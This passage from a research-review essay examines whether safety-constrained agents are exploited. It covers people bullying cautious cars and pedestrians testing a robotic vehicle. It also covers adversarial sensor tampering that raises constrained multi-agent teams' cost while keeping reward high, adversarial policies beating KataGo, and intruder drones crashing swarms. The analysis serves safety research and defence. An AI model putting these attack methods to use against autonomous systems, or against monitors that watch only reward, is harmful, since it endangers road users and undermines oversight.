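Limiting one's own options can also be an advantage. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer bets a third party $5,000 that they will not pay more than $16,000. Including the lost bet, any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

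Schelling's buyer is unable to concede, but A's collision limit has the opposite effect because it commits A to giving way. If A could commit to always going, B would do best by yielding and A would earn 2. But A cannot make this commitment, because it would break its limit if B went in more than 0.1% of encounters.

Some safety constraints make it harder for an agent to give way. A bus with standing passengers may be limited in how hard it can brake. If other drivers know this, they have to let it through when it is too close to stop gently. A rule against stopping on a railway crossing has the same effect. Whether a constraint weakens its holder therefore depends on which actions it rules out.

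A's own collision limit could even help A in one case. A earns 1.07 in the constrained equilibrium described earlier, where A goes in 1/11 of encounters and B in 1.1%, compared with 0.91 in the matching equilibrium without the constraint. A does better because B goes less often. But this equilibrium is the tipping point in the table above. If B goes slightly more often than 1.1%, A has to cut back, and B soon takes the crossing for itself.

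Schelling stressed that a commitment works only if the other side can see it and cannot easily get it undone. In his example, the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. If both sides commit before hearing from each other, they reach a stalemate, which at the crossing would be a crash. In *The Art of Commitment*, he also observes that being thought rational and in control does not always help in deterrence. At a crossing, other drivers may give way to someone who seems reckless and go ahead of a vehicle known to be careful.

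Schelling also imagines a society in which only the members of one sect can make unbreakable promises. If everyone knows who belongs to it, the members have the advantage in bargaining, because only they can make a final offer. A vehicle with a published collision limit is also known to be bound by a commitment, but the commitment is to give way. Other road users can therefore go first without testing whether it will yield, though only experiments can show whether people actually treat cautious machines this way.

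## Do people take advantage of cautious machines?

If vehicle A always gives way at the crossing, B earns most by going every time. People in B's position might not do so, perhaps because they don't notice that the machine gives way or because they feel it would be unfair to exploit this. Most of the machines in the following studies follow fixed rules, so the studies test whether people exploit a constraint, but not whether they can teach a learning machine to yield, as B does when it pushes up A's multiplier.

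### The one-lane bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses an online driving game with a one-lane bridge. The participant steers one car with the arrow keys, and a program steers another coming from the opposite side. One of the cars starts noticeably closer to the bridge and has the right of way. Each participant played 20 rounds and started closer in half of them. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to reach the other side. All participants were from the US and signed up through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

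Eighteen participants met a cautious car. When the car had the right of way, it tried to cross but backed off if the participant drove onto the bridge. The researchers counted it as bullying if the participant then finished first, or blocked the car until the round ended after 26 seconds.

The other 37 participants met a car that drove the same way until they bullied it. In the next round, the car took the bridge first and crossed so slowly that the participant could earn no more than 2 cents. It drove normally again after a round in which the participant respected the right of way. The researchers planned this punishment with a simplified version of the game, where crossing first earns a person about 12 cents and crossing second earns 10. Bullying therefore gained a participant about 2 cents, and the punishment cost them at least 8.

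| Participants who | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Never bullied | 2 | 6 |
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

About 15% of participants never bullied the car. The two cars behaved identically until the first act of bullying, so Cooper and colleagues compared only the 47 people who bullied at least once. Everyone who bullied the cautious car did so again, while 14 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car stopped after the first time (p = 0.0016). Most of the other 17 stopped after a few more rounds.

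Participants usually needed a few rounds to discover that the cautious car would back off. They then tended to bully it at every opportunity, and one explained that "the other car was completely submissive". Most knew this was unfair. Only 32% of the group with the cautious car called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the group with the punishing car. The two groups rated the car's driving as fair about equally often (91% and 85%). These percentages need some caution, because no whole number of people out of 18 gives 32%, and none out of 37 gives 85%. The ratings may come from groups of a different size.

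The punishing car also sounded its horn while a participant bullied it and throughout the round of punishment. Cooper and colleagues noticed informally that without the horn, people did not understand why the car behaved as it did. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the punishment and the horn, although participants' comments suggest that the lost money mattered more.

The group with the cautious car is direct evidence that people will exploit a machine that always gives way, even for 2 cents a round. But nobody could get hurt, and the car had no passengers to delay. Also, no group met a human driver who gave way just as reliably, so the experiment does not show that people treat machines worse than they would treat such a person.

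### Pedestrians and a real vehicle

A vehicle that stops whenever someone steps in front of it may hardly move on a busy street, because pedestrians learn that they can always go first. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In 2018, Fox and colleagues proposed a model called Sequential Chicken, in which the vehicle yields often but not always.

The model divides the paths of the pedestrian and the vehicle into squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). If one slows down and the other does not, the faster one passes first. If they keep choosing the same speed, they stay level and eventually collide. The model measures everything in seconds, including the harm from a collision, so one number is enough to describe how a person weighs risk against delay.

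A simplified version shows how the equilibrium works. Suppose that a player loses one second by slowing down and three seconds in a collision. On the last turn before the collision point, each player slows down with probability 1/3. A player who goes fast then loses two seconds on average, because the other player also goes fast with probability 2/3. A player who slows down loses one second for certain and has a 1/3 chance of losing three more, which also averages two seconds. One turn earlier, players who stay level still have the last turn to play, where they lose two seconds on average rather than three, so the probability of slowing down falls to 1/4. Going back two more turns, it is 1/6 and then 1/10. If players lost 100 seconds in a collision, the probability would be between 46% and 50% on all four turns. People who care more about collisions therefore start to yield much earlier.

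In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the model with a real one-passenger vehicle. It moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and chose its speeds as if a collision were as bad as a 100-second delay. The 27 volunteers each made 20 crossings. They had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of normal walking speed. They were told that the vehicle might let them pass or try to pass in front of them.

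The researchers analysed 572 recorded states in which the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive at about the same time. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after the pedestrian won, and further away after the pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests but also pushed the result towards an even split, so the 57% does not measure how much people took advantage of the vehicle.

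Pedestrians rarely yielded while still four metres from the crossing point, but almost all had yielded by the time they reached it. The model fitted this pattern best with a collision penalty of only three seconds. A collision at 0.2 metres per second would probably not have hurt them, and they knew that a safety operator was in the vehicle, so the low penalty need not mean that they were almost indifferent to being hit. The penalty may also partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss, since the model counts being very close to the vehicle as a collision. The model fitted poorly within the last metre, where it predicted that about half of the pedestrians who got that far would yield, but nearly all of them did.

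The operator had to hold down a handle to keep the vehicle moving, and releasing the handle cut the power, so the operator acted as a shield in the sense used earlier. There were three emergency stops in 540 crossings. The people involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive otherwise. This is the study's clearest evidence of people exploiting a hard constraint, though it comes from only three incidents and the participants' own explanations.

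Soni and Fox showed that a vehicle can play Sequential Chicken with real pedestrians, and that the model describes much of the pedestrians' behaviour at the speeds tested. They did not test a vehicle that always yields. To find out whether playing the game reduces exploitation, researchers would have to let similar pedestrians meet the same vehicle both when it always yields and when it plays the game.

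### Do people treat machines differently from people?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared human and machine partners in nine experiments. Participants played one round of a simple game for money, either with another person or with an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people had with each other in the same game, so the two kinds of partner differed in what participants knew about them but not in how often they cooperated.

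In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between two outcomes: 70 points each, or 100 points for the second player and none for the first. The equal split was chosen by 75% of second players when the first player was human, but by only 34% when it was an AI.

| Share of participants who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
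| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | 43% | 22% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

Karpus and colleagues designed the reciprocity game to test whether people return a favour that cannot have been selfish. The participant makes the last decision, after their partner has taken a risk with no prospect of earning more from it. Participants who kept everything felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

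In chicken, 70% of participants expected the AI to cooperate, about the same as the 67% who expected it of a human, so distrust does not explain these results. Nor did people simply want to beat a machine. In stag hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns less than by cooperating. Few participants did this, and the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant.

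Chicken is the closest match to the crossing. Both players get 70 points if they cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 100 and the other 20. Against a partner who cooperates 69% of the time, defecting earns 69 points on average and cooperating earns about 55. A purely selfish player would therefore defect against either a human or an AI. Most participants cooperated with both, but fewer did so with the AI. This difference is less certain than the one in the Trust game. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated with it. The researchers attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative during the pandemic.

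The AI in these games was not bound to cooperate, and participants knew only that its developers wanted it to reason like a human. The results therefore show how willing people are to exploit a machine they expect to cooperate. They may exploit it more if they know it must cooperate. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, predicted this in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, where she describes a robot that is "cooperative no matter what".

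The effect also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players cooperated with an AI and 66% with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two rates were almost the same. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

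The paper's abstract describes exploitation as absent in Japan, but the data can't establish this. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size the researchers observed, if one exists. There is better evidence that the effect is weaker in Japan than in the US, at least for the Trust game (the Japanese participants did not play Chicken).

In most of these experiments, nobody benefited from the points the AI earned. Some participants in the follow-up experiments learned that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and people still exploited it in the Trust game. But a person who holds up a self-driving taxi delays a passenger they may be able to see. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer if its earnings went to another person.

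### Machines that always cooperate

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested how people respond to different kinds of machine partner. Their 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before every round. Some partners were human, and others were AI agents based on large language models and instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents considered both their own interest and the common interest, but gave slightly more weight to their own.

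The cooperative agents kept their promises and cooperated almost every time, but people cooperated with them significantly less than with other humans and broke more of their promises to them. The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then did not, yet people cooperated with them about as much as with humans. Across all the agents, people cooperated most when an agent occasionally broke its promises, and far less when it did so often.

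This doesn't prove that the broken promises caused people to cooperate, because the agents' instructions also changed how they wrote to their partners, and participants agreed to cooperate with the fair agents more often than with any other kind of partner. But the result does show that a machine can cooperate reliably and still get less cooperation in return than a less reliable one.

Reviews of this research differ in emphasis. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with each individual user, exploitation may become the norm. It also describes a simulation in which adapting agents became less cooperative when they met sufficiently cooperative automated agents. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) agrees that people often cooperate less with machines, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken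 or strengthen cooperation overall.

### From surveys to traffic

Before many drivers had encountered a self-driving car, the London School of Economics asked 12,000 people in 11 European countries how they might behave towards one, according to Discover's *Volvo fears human drivers will bully driverless cars*. A British participant quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Human drivers will probably bully self-driving cars* expected the cars to give way: "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round."

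Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, asked 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea how likely they were to do eleven aggressive things in traffic, such as overtaking a slow car on the wrong side. Each participant saw scenarios involving either a human driver or an automated vehicle. People reported a greater intention to bully automated vehicles than human drivers. Dislike of the technology explained very little of this, since the correlation between attitudes to automated vehicles and the intention to bully them was only −0.09.

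People may consider it less wrong to take advantage of a machine than of a person. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video of a driver braking hard in front of another car. Participants judged the braking less harshly if they believed the car behind was automated, but only if the questions reminded them of this.

Other surveys found little or no difference. *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, a talk that summarises this research, describes two of them. In Liu (2022), people said they would be about as polite to automated vehicles as to human drivers. In *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, Wong's survey of 600 drivers in the UK and Hong Kong, the only difference was that people were more likely to keep driving in front of an automated vehicle when they thought they had the right of way. Insisting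 on one's right of way is not bullying, although a vehicle that yields too readily might encourage people to do it more confidently.

These surveys all measure what people say they would do, but Liu also reports a 2022 field experiment, led by Soni, that measured actual driving. A human drove a car that appeared to be automated, and other drivers decided when to pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps than with an ordinary car and left less room after overtaking it. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but drivers may accept a smaller gap because they trust an automated vehicle to react quickly, without intending to force it to brake. In either case, the vehicle has less room to stay within a collision limit.

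### Robotaxis that stopped giving way

Not all mistreatment of self-driving cars is exploitation. Headlines from 2018 and 2019 that Liu collected mention a slashed tyre and a pointed gun in connection with Waymo's vans, and rude gestures at Uber's cars. People who do these things may be hostile to the cars, but they don't gain time or money from the cars' caution, unlike a driver who goes first at a junction because the other car always waits.

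Waymo's driverless taxis used to wait in this way. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the journalist Katherine Bindley says that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo would "always let you go". This is the outcome at the crossing in which A always yields and B always goes.

By late 2025, Waymo's cars had become more assertive. Bindley (2025) reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymos in San Francisco were changing lanes in tunnels and driving off as soon as a pedestrian had passed in front of them. At a four-way stop, one set off alongside another car instead of waiting its turn. Police stopped another after an illegal U-turn. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars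 "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand the service in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

The company did not say that other drivers were exploiting its cars. Excessive caution can cause problems even if nobody takes advantage of it. One passenger told Bindley that her Waymo once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Waymos now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. This change makes the cars less passive, but no less likely to yield to someone who pushes in.

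Waymo reports that, compared with human drivers, its cars have had 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. This figure combines driving from before and after the change, so it does not show whether the more assertive cars are as safe as the cautious ones were.

Waymo also regularly updates the software that controls how its cars drive, so the fleet can adapt to other road users over months even if each car follows fixed rules between updates. Some people noticed the change without an announcement. One pedestrian whom Bindley interviewed guessed that the company had made the cars more aggressive when one accelerated just after he had passed in front of it. The article contains only individual observations. Measuring exploitation on the road would require counting how often drivers and pedestrians go out of turn in front of these cars before and after an update.

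## Can trained multi-agent systems be driven to break their constraints?

A trained team can rarely break its constraints in ordinary tests and still break them when someone deliberately attacks it. An attacker can falsify what the agents observe, or act in the same environment in ways they handle badly, as another driver might do to vehicle A at the crossing. Researchers have tested false observations on teams trained with constraints, but the evidence on attacks through behavior comes mainly from Go programs and drone swarms that had no learned constraint.

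### False sensor readings

In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) tested trained teams. At every step, an adversary slightly altered the sensor readings of some agents but not others. All the agents kept following their trained policies. The adversary tried to raise the team's cost without lowering its reward.

The tests covered four algorithms. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian update agents in sequence. Like MAPPO-Lagrangian, HASAC-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, but it learns from a replay buffer. WCMASAC limits the average cost of the worst outcomes rather than of all outcomes.

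In the main test, six agents controlled two simulated robot hands that had to turn objects around each other. A step had a cost of 1 if one particular finger moved beyond its permitted range. The adversary altered the readings of three randomly chosen agents, changing each number by at most 0.06. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues also added random noise of up to the same size. The averages per episode were:

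| Algorithm | Correct readings | Random noise | Readings altered by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | cost 66.1, reward 526.3 | cost 128.8, reward 497.4 | cost 129.8, reward 537.6 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | cost 0.0, reward 618.7 | cost 0.0, reward 597.4 | cost 21.4, reward 626.6 |
| WCMASAC | cost 7.2, reward 632.9 | cost 8.1, reward 609.7 | cost 26.3, reward 634.9 |
| HASAC-Lag | cost 26.9, reward 542.7 | cost 46.9, reward 501.9 | cost 46.8, reward 552.4 |

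The adversary raised costs for all four algorithms. For MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise raised them as much as deliberate tampering did, so these policies were fragile to almost any error in their readings. The adversary's main advantage over noise in these two cases was that it kept the reward up. MAPPO-Lagrangian and WCMASAC coped well with noise and failed only when the adversary chose the errors.

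The results varied widely. The reported cost was 21.4 ± 9.6 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 129.8 ± 41.5 for MACPO. MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward went from 618.7 to 626.6, a small change compared with its spread of 37.3, so it is safer to conclude that the reward did not visibly fall than that it rose.

Zhu and colleagues also do not state the cost limits they used. MAPPO-Lagrangian's agents would clearly have violated a hard constraint on the finger. But the published figures do not show whether a cost of 21.4 exceeded their limit on average cost, or whether MACPO was already over its limit with correct readings.

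The other two benchmarks were a simulated running robot, which had to keep away from moving obstacles, and a road intersection without traffic lights. On the running robot, costs rose for all four algorithms as the adversary altered the readings of more agents. The intersection is the benchmark most like the crossing, but the researchers used it only to compare versions of their method, in tests with WCMASAC where one of six vehicles received false readings.

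### Why the reward gives no warning

An operator who watches only the reward could miss these failures. A constrained agent gives up some reward to keep its cost down, so an error that makes it less careful can raise both reward and cost.

Suppose B goes in 2.5% of encounters at the crossing. A can then go in at most 4% of them without exceeding the collision limit, for an average reward of about 1.00. If false readings always make the road look clear, A goes every time. Its average reward rises to 1.70, as it might if A had learned to drive better, but its collision rate is now 25 times the limit.

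One version of the tampering in the study was designed to raise reward rather than cost. With three HASAC-Lag agents affected, it raised the team's reward from 542.7 to 586.4 and its cost from 26.9 to 50.1, a slightly larger cost increase than the version that targeted cost produced. On the running robot, the reward-targeting version caused the highest costs for every algorithm. Reward and cost therefore need to be monitored separately after deployment, just as a constrained Markov game keeps them separate in training.

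### How teammates partly compensate

In a team already at its limit, the unaffected agents have to offset any cost that the others add. Zhu and colleagues call this response cooperative resistance. If the vehicles at the crossing share a collision limit and false readings make A go twice as often, B can restore the collision rate by going half as often.

The proof shows that a compensating response exists for small changes, provided the unaffected agents have some influence over the cost. It assumes that these agents choose their best permitted response to the new situation, which agents that have finished learning may not do. For example, B compensates only if its trained policy already reacts to signs that A is about to go, such as A's speed.

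The experiments give some indirect support. At the intersection, predictions of the unaffected vehicles' next actions were more accurate when they included compensation, especially when costs were high. These vehicles also changed their actions more from step to step as costs rose. This could be a sign of compensation, but vehicles in danger would probably move more abruptly anyway.

When choosing the false readings, an adversary can account for how the teammates will respond. Doing so raised MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost to 21.4, compared with 18.6 for an earlier method that ignored the response. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 5.57, so the true advantage could be close to zero. In seven of the 24 comparisons with earlier methods in the paper's appendix, the interval for the extra cost includes zero. The reported intervals and p-values are consistent with only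 five paired runs per comparison.

### Does the constraint create the weakness?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that safety rules can make a team of agents easier for an adversary to attack, because agents that rely on each other to stay within shared limits become more predictable.

The study cannot establish this, because every system it tested had a constraint, including those in the appendices. A proper control would be the same agents trained without a constraint and given readings altered in the same way. The comparison would need to include both the increase in cost and the final cost, because an unconstrained team that went from 100 to 110, for example, would have a smaller increase than MAPPO-Lagrangian but would still be much less safe.

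Another, simpler explanation is that small changes to a neural network's input can change its output a great deal. Earlier work cited in the paper found this in reinforcement learning agents without safety constraints. Random noise, which involves no knowledge of how the agents coordinate, nearly doubled MACPO's cost. The researchers also did not measure whether constrained agents were more predictable than others.

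Part of the claim is still plausible. An unconstrained agent has already taken whatever reward it could find through unsafe behaviour, whereas a constrained agent has not. Errors that push an agent towards reward can therefore change a constrained agent's behaviour more. That would explain a larger increase in cost, but it would not mean that the agent was safer without the constraint.

The adversary in these tests also had far more information than a rival normally would. It had access to the true state of the whole environment, the agents' policies and the critics, which the agents need only during training. Computing the false readings for the robot hands took about 0.6 seconds per step, too slow for a robot that acts several times a second. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed full access, and leave tests with less of it to future work.

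They also prove an upper bound on how much tampering can raise the cost from a given state. The bound grows with the square of the number of affected agents, so it is nine times as large for three agents as for one. They take this as a sign that affecting more agents could do more harm than making larger changes to the readings of a few. But an upper bound doesn't show how fast the actual cost grows. In the robot-hand test, the cost-seeking version raised the cost 1.6 to 3.2 times as much with three affected agents as with one.

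The square comes from multiplying two worst cases. With m affected agents, the joint policy can move up to m times as far, and each change of joint action can affect the cost up to m times as much. The total discounted cost has a maximum, so the second factor cannot keep growing. The earlier bound for drifting partners uses this maximum and grows only in proportion to the number of agents that change.

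### Opponents that only play the game

At the crossing, B cannot tamper with A's camera readings, but it can choose how to drive. A defence against false readings, such as checking one sensor against another, would not help A because its readings are accurate.

Researchers have trained opponents to exploit other agents in this way, using the method described earlier for approximating exploitability. They call these opponents adversarial policies. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained them in simulated sports in *Adversarial Policies* (2019).

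The best-known case is the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Although the opponents did not play Go well, they won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders that ordinary opponents had not exposed. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

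KataGo's developers had already trained some versions against the attack, but those versions remained vulnerable. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old one.

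KataGo had no safety constraint, and its opponents gained by winning, not by causing harm. The experiments are still relevant to constraints because people usually test those with ordinary partners too. KataGo's excellent results against ordinary players gave no sign that one style of play would beat it almost every time. Similarly, a vehicle with a low collision rate could still crash in most encounters with drivers who behave in a particular way. A system that passed a test against one trained adversary could also fail against the next.

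### Drones that crash while avoiding an intruder

Collision avoidance gives an outsider a way to influence a drone without touching it or its data. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022) searched for ways to disrupt four swarm algorithms with an intruding drone. The intruder flew near the swarm without ramming it, for example against a drone's direction of flight or between two drones. A mission counted as a failure if a drone in the swarm crashed or the swarm took more than about twice its usual time.

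In one mission, four drones carried an object on strings while an obstacle moved nearby. Each drone chose its direction by adding a pull towards the goal to pushes away from the obstacle and from an intruder. When the intruder flew between two of the drones, the sum sent the leader straight into the obstacle. The swarm could avoid this obstacle without an intruder present. Jung and colleagues reproduced the crash with real drones in their laboratory, and the whole swarm fell to the ground while the intruder stayed in the air.

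Simulated tests, run for 24 hours on each algorithm, revealed 42 distinct failures. In 28 of them a drone crashed, and in the other 14 the mission stalled or became very slow. In one search algorithm, the drones were so sensitive to outside objects that they hit each other while avoiding the intruder. Making them less sensitive solved the problem. In three of the algorithms, the drones instead detected objects too late, and a single intruder could slow down the entire swarm.

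The repairs could also conflict. In the swarm that carried the object, one repair made the drones wait for those that had fallen behind, and another made them avoid obstacles more strongly. With both repairs, the swarm often got stuck near obstacles. After Jung and colleagues weakened the avoidance, another 24-hour search found no failures in that algorithm.

These algorithms follow hand-written rules, so the results show how avoidance can fail but not how a learned constraint would respond. *LiTelFuzz* (2024) describes a later search method that also uses attack drones to find faults in swarm algorithms.

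False data can also cause similar crashes. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes how false position readings for one drone lead to collisions when other drones react to it. Its search tools found such weaknesses more often in larger swarms. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* reports that a single piece of false data could push robots off course or make them collide, in tests that included real drones. Only the first robot in such a chain receives false information, and the rest respond normally to what it does, much as they would to an intruder.

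### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether B can earn more because A has a constraint. The adversary of Zhu and colleagues faced constrained teams but had no task of its own. The Go opponents gained by exploiting a program, but that program had no constraint. The intruding drones had no mission except to disrupt the swarm.

A brief search of preprints on 4 December 2026 found no experiment that trains a self-interested agent against a constrained learner and measures how much that agent gains. Two studies come close. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition* (2022), an agent that adapted to one exploiting opponent became easier for a second opponent to exploit. In that paper, "safe" means hard to exploit, and the agent had no separate limit on harm.

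*SA-IGA* (2018) concerns learners that give some weight to the other player's reward. Against a selfish opponent in the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner gradually stopped doing so and reached the Nash equilibrium, which protected it from exploitation. A vehicle with a safety constraint cannot protect itself this way, because it must keep its collision limit even when another driver takes advantage of it.

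The crossing would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could train A with a collision limit and a multiplier while B learns only to maximise its own reward, then repeat the training from the same starting policies without A's limit. The difference in B's final reward would be B's gain from the constraint. For the range of starting policies considered earlier, the predicted gain is about 1.6 per encounter. That prediction assumes A adapts faster than B, so the experiment should also vary A's learning speed. A third set of runs, with A's multiplier held constant, would show how much of B's gain depends on B pushing the multiplier up.

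## What makes a constrained agent harder to exploit?

B can exploit A at the crossing because B gets a high reward for going first and A's limit keeps the risk of a collision low. Some remedies make going first less rewarding for B, and others let A give way less often. There are no direct experiments, so the evidence for each remedy comes from related problems.

### A small chance of not yielding

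If A sometimes goes regardless, B must weigh the extra reward against the chance of a collision. Suppose a collision gives B a reward of −L, where L has been 10 so far, and A goes with probability p. B earns 2(1 − p) − Lp by going and 1 − p by yielding, so it prefers to yield when p is above 1/(L + 1). With L = 10, this threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%, as found earlier.

A's worst-case constraint forbids a threat of this size because it caps p at 0.1%, and a hard constraint forbids any threat. An average constraint permits the threat while B rarely goes. If B goes in 1% of encounters, A can go in 10% of them and stay exactly at its limit. If the limit applies to A's long-run record, earlier encounters without a collision can also allow A to make a threat later. If A goes in 1/11 of encounters and B goes in 2.5%, they collide about 2.3 times per 1,000 encounters, and 1,300 earlier encounters without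 a collision would offset the excess from those 1,000.

The worse a crash is for B, the smaller the threat can be. If L is more than 999, A can deter B by going in 0.1% of encounters, which satisfies even the worst-case constraint. In Sequential Chicken, the model that Soni and Fox tested with pedestrians, the chance of not yielding can also be very small but is never zero. They would expect people to consider a real collision as bad as a delay of millions of seconds. A one-in-a-million chance of the vehicle not yielding would then be enough to deter a pedestrian who loses one second by waiting. But the penalty that best fitted their volunteers' behaviour was three seconds, which would require a chance of one in three. A designer who relied on the wrong figure would make the threat either too small to deter people or far more dangerous than necessary. People would also have to learn about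 a one-in-a-million threat some other way, because hardly anyone would ever see a vehicle carry it out.

A threat only deters people who notice it and can respond. If a distracted driver or a child goes first in 1% of encounters whatever A does, a threat of 1/11 causes collisions in 0.09% of encounters, just within A's limit. At 2%, the collision rate exceeds the limit. The people hit are those least able to avoid it, which is hard to defend where a collision could cause serious injury, even if the average collision rate is acceptable. To let their vehicle play the game, Soni and Fox had to hide pedestrians from its obstacle-avoidance software and rely on a human operator to stop it.

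They also describe a milder threat, where the vehicle comes uncomfortably close instead of risking a crash. Suppose A always stops in time but first edges forward, which costs B an amount x in discomfort. B then earns 2 − x by going and 1 by yielding, so it yields if x is more than 1. This threat doesn't require a collision, but A gives up some stopping distance and would violate a hard limit on how close it may come. The pedestrian experiment does not show how well this works, because the model uses a single penalty for collisions and near misses.

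### Punishing a rival later

A could also let B through and delay it the next time they meet. According to the folk theorem of game theory, players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish each other later. Cooper and colleagues look for the punishment that costs the punisher least:

maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)) subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

V_A and V_B are the two players' expected rewards, and M(π_A) is B's best response to A's policy. A therefore maximises its own expected reward while keeping B's at or below θ, even when B plays its best response. The solution is a Stackelberg punishment. Without the cap θ, it would be a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy and the other responds to it.

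On the one-lane bridge described earlier, a player earns 13 cents minus one cent for every two-second step. If the car crosses first at normal speed, the person still gets 10 cents. If the cap on the person's reward, θ, is 10 cents or more, the car therefore does best by always going first. A lower cap forces the car to cross slowly, which reduces both rewards. Cooper and colleagues set θ at 2 cents, so the person must take 11 steps to reach the other side. The car does this by blocking the bridge for nine steps, or 18 seconds. It could punish the person more by blocking the bridge forever, but then it would never arrive either.

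Caps of 12 cents or more are labeled "yield", but the formula alone would not make the car yield, because the car earns more by going first and still stays within the cap. In the experiment, a separate rule made the car yield.

Bullying gained a person about 2 cents and the punishment cost at least 8, so the threat deters anyone who thinks the chance of punishment is above 1/4. It stopped many participants, but they always met the same car in the next round, whereas a driver on a city street may never meet that car again. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 10 chance of meeting another car from the same fleet soon afterwards, and the fleet recognises the driver half the time. The chance of punishment is then 1 in 20, and the fleet would have to take away more than 40 cents, the total from five rounds of punishment at 8 cents each. If the fleet mistakes one driver for another, it punishes someone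 who did nothing wrong.

Delay has the advantage of not using up a constrained agent's collision allowance. But the car has to reach the bridge first and stay there, and it can't stay if it must back off whenever someone drives at it. Cooper and colleagues leave the interaction with built-in safety features to future work. Blocking also delays the car's own passengers and the traffic behind. The computation is demanding too. Cooper and colleagues' simplified game has only 16 arrangements of the two cars, but its tree of possible moves has 2.6 million nodes. With simultaneous moves or random outcomes, the problem becomes NP-hard.

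### Margins that depend on trust

A barrier filter that assumes the worst of every agent is needlessly cautious around considerate ones. Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou (2022), in *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, let each robot adjust its caution to how another robot moves. Their filter uses the earlier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh, but α changes over time.

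The boats discussed earlier were 17 metres apart, with a safety distance of 15 metres. At that separation, α = 1 limits their combined closing speed to 1.88 metres per second. The limit is proportional to α, so it is 3.76 for α = 2 and 0.94 for α = 0.5. If the other boat approaches at 1 metre per second, a boat with α = 0.5 has to back away slightly. Changing α does not change the safety distance, because h is zero there and α has no effect.

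The robot calculates trust from two scores between 0 and 1. The first, ρ_d, measures how much room the other robot leaves beyond the worst movement that the first robot could still compensate for. The second, ρ_θ, is higher if the other robot turns away from its direct route in order to keep clear. If m is the lowest acceptable value of ρ_d, trust is

(ρ_d − m) × ρ_θ if ρ_d is at least m

(ρ_d − m) × (1 − ρ_θ) otherwise

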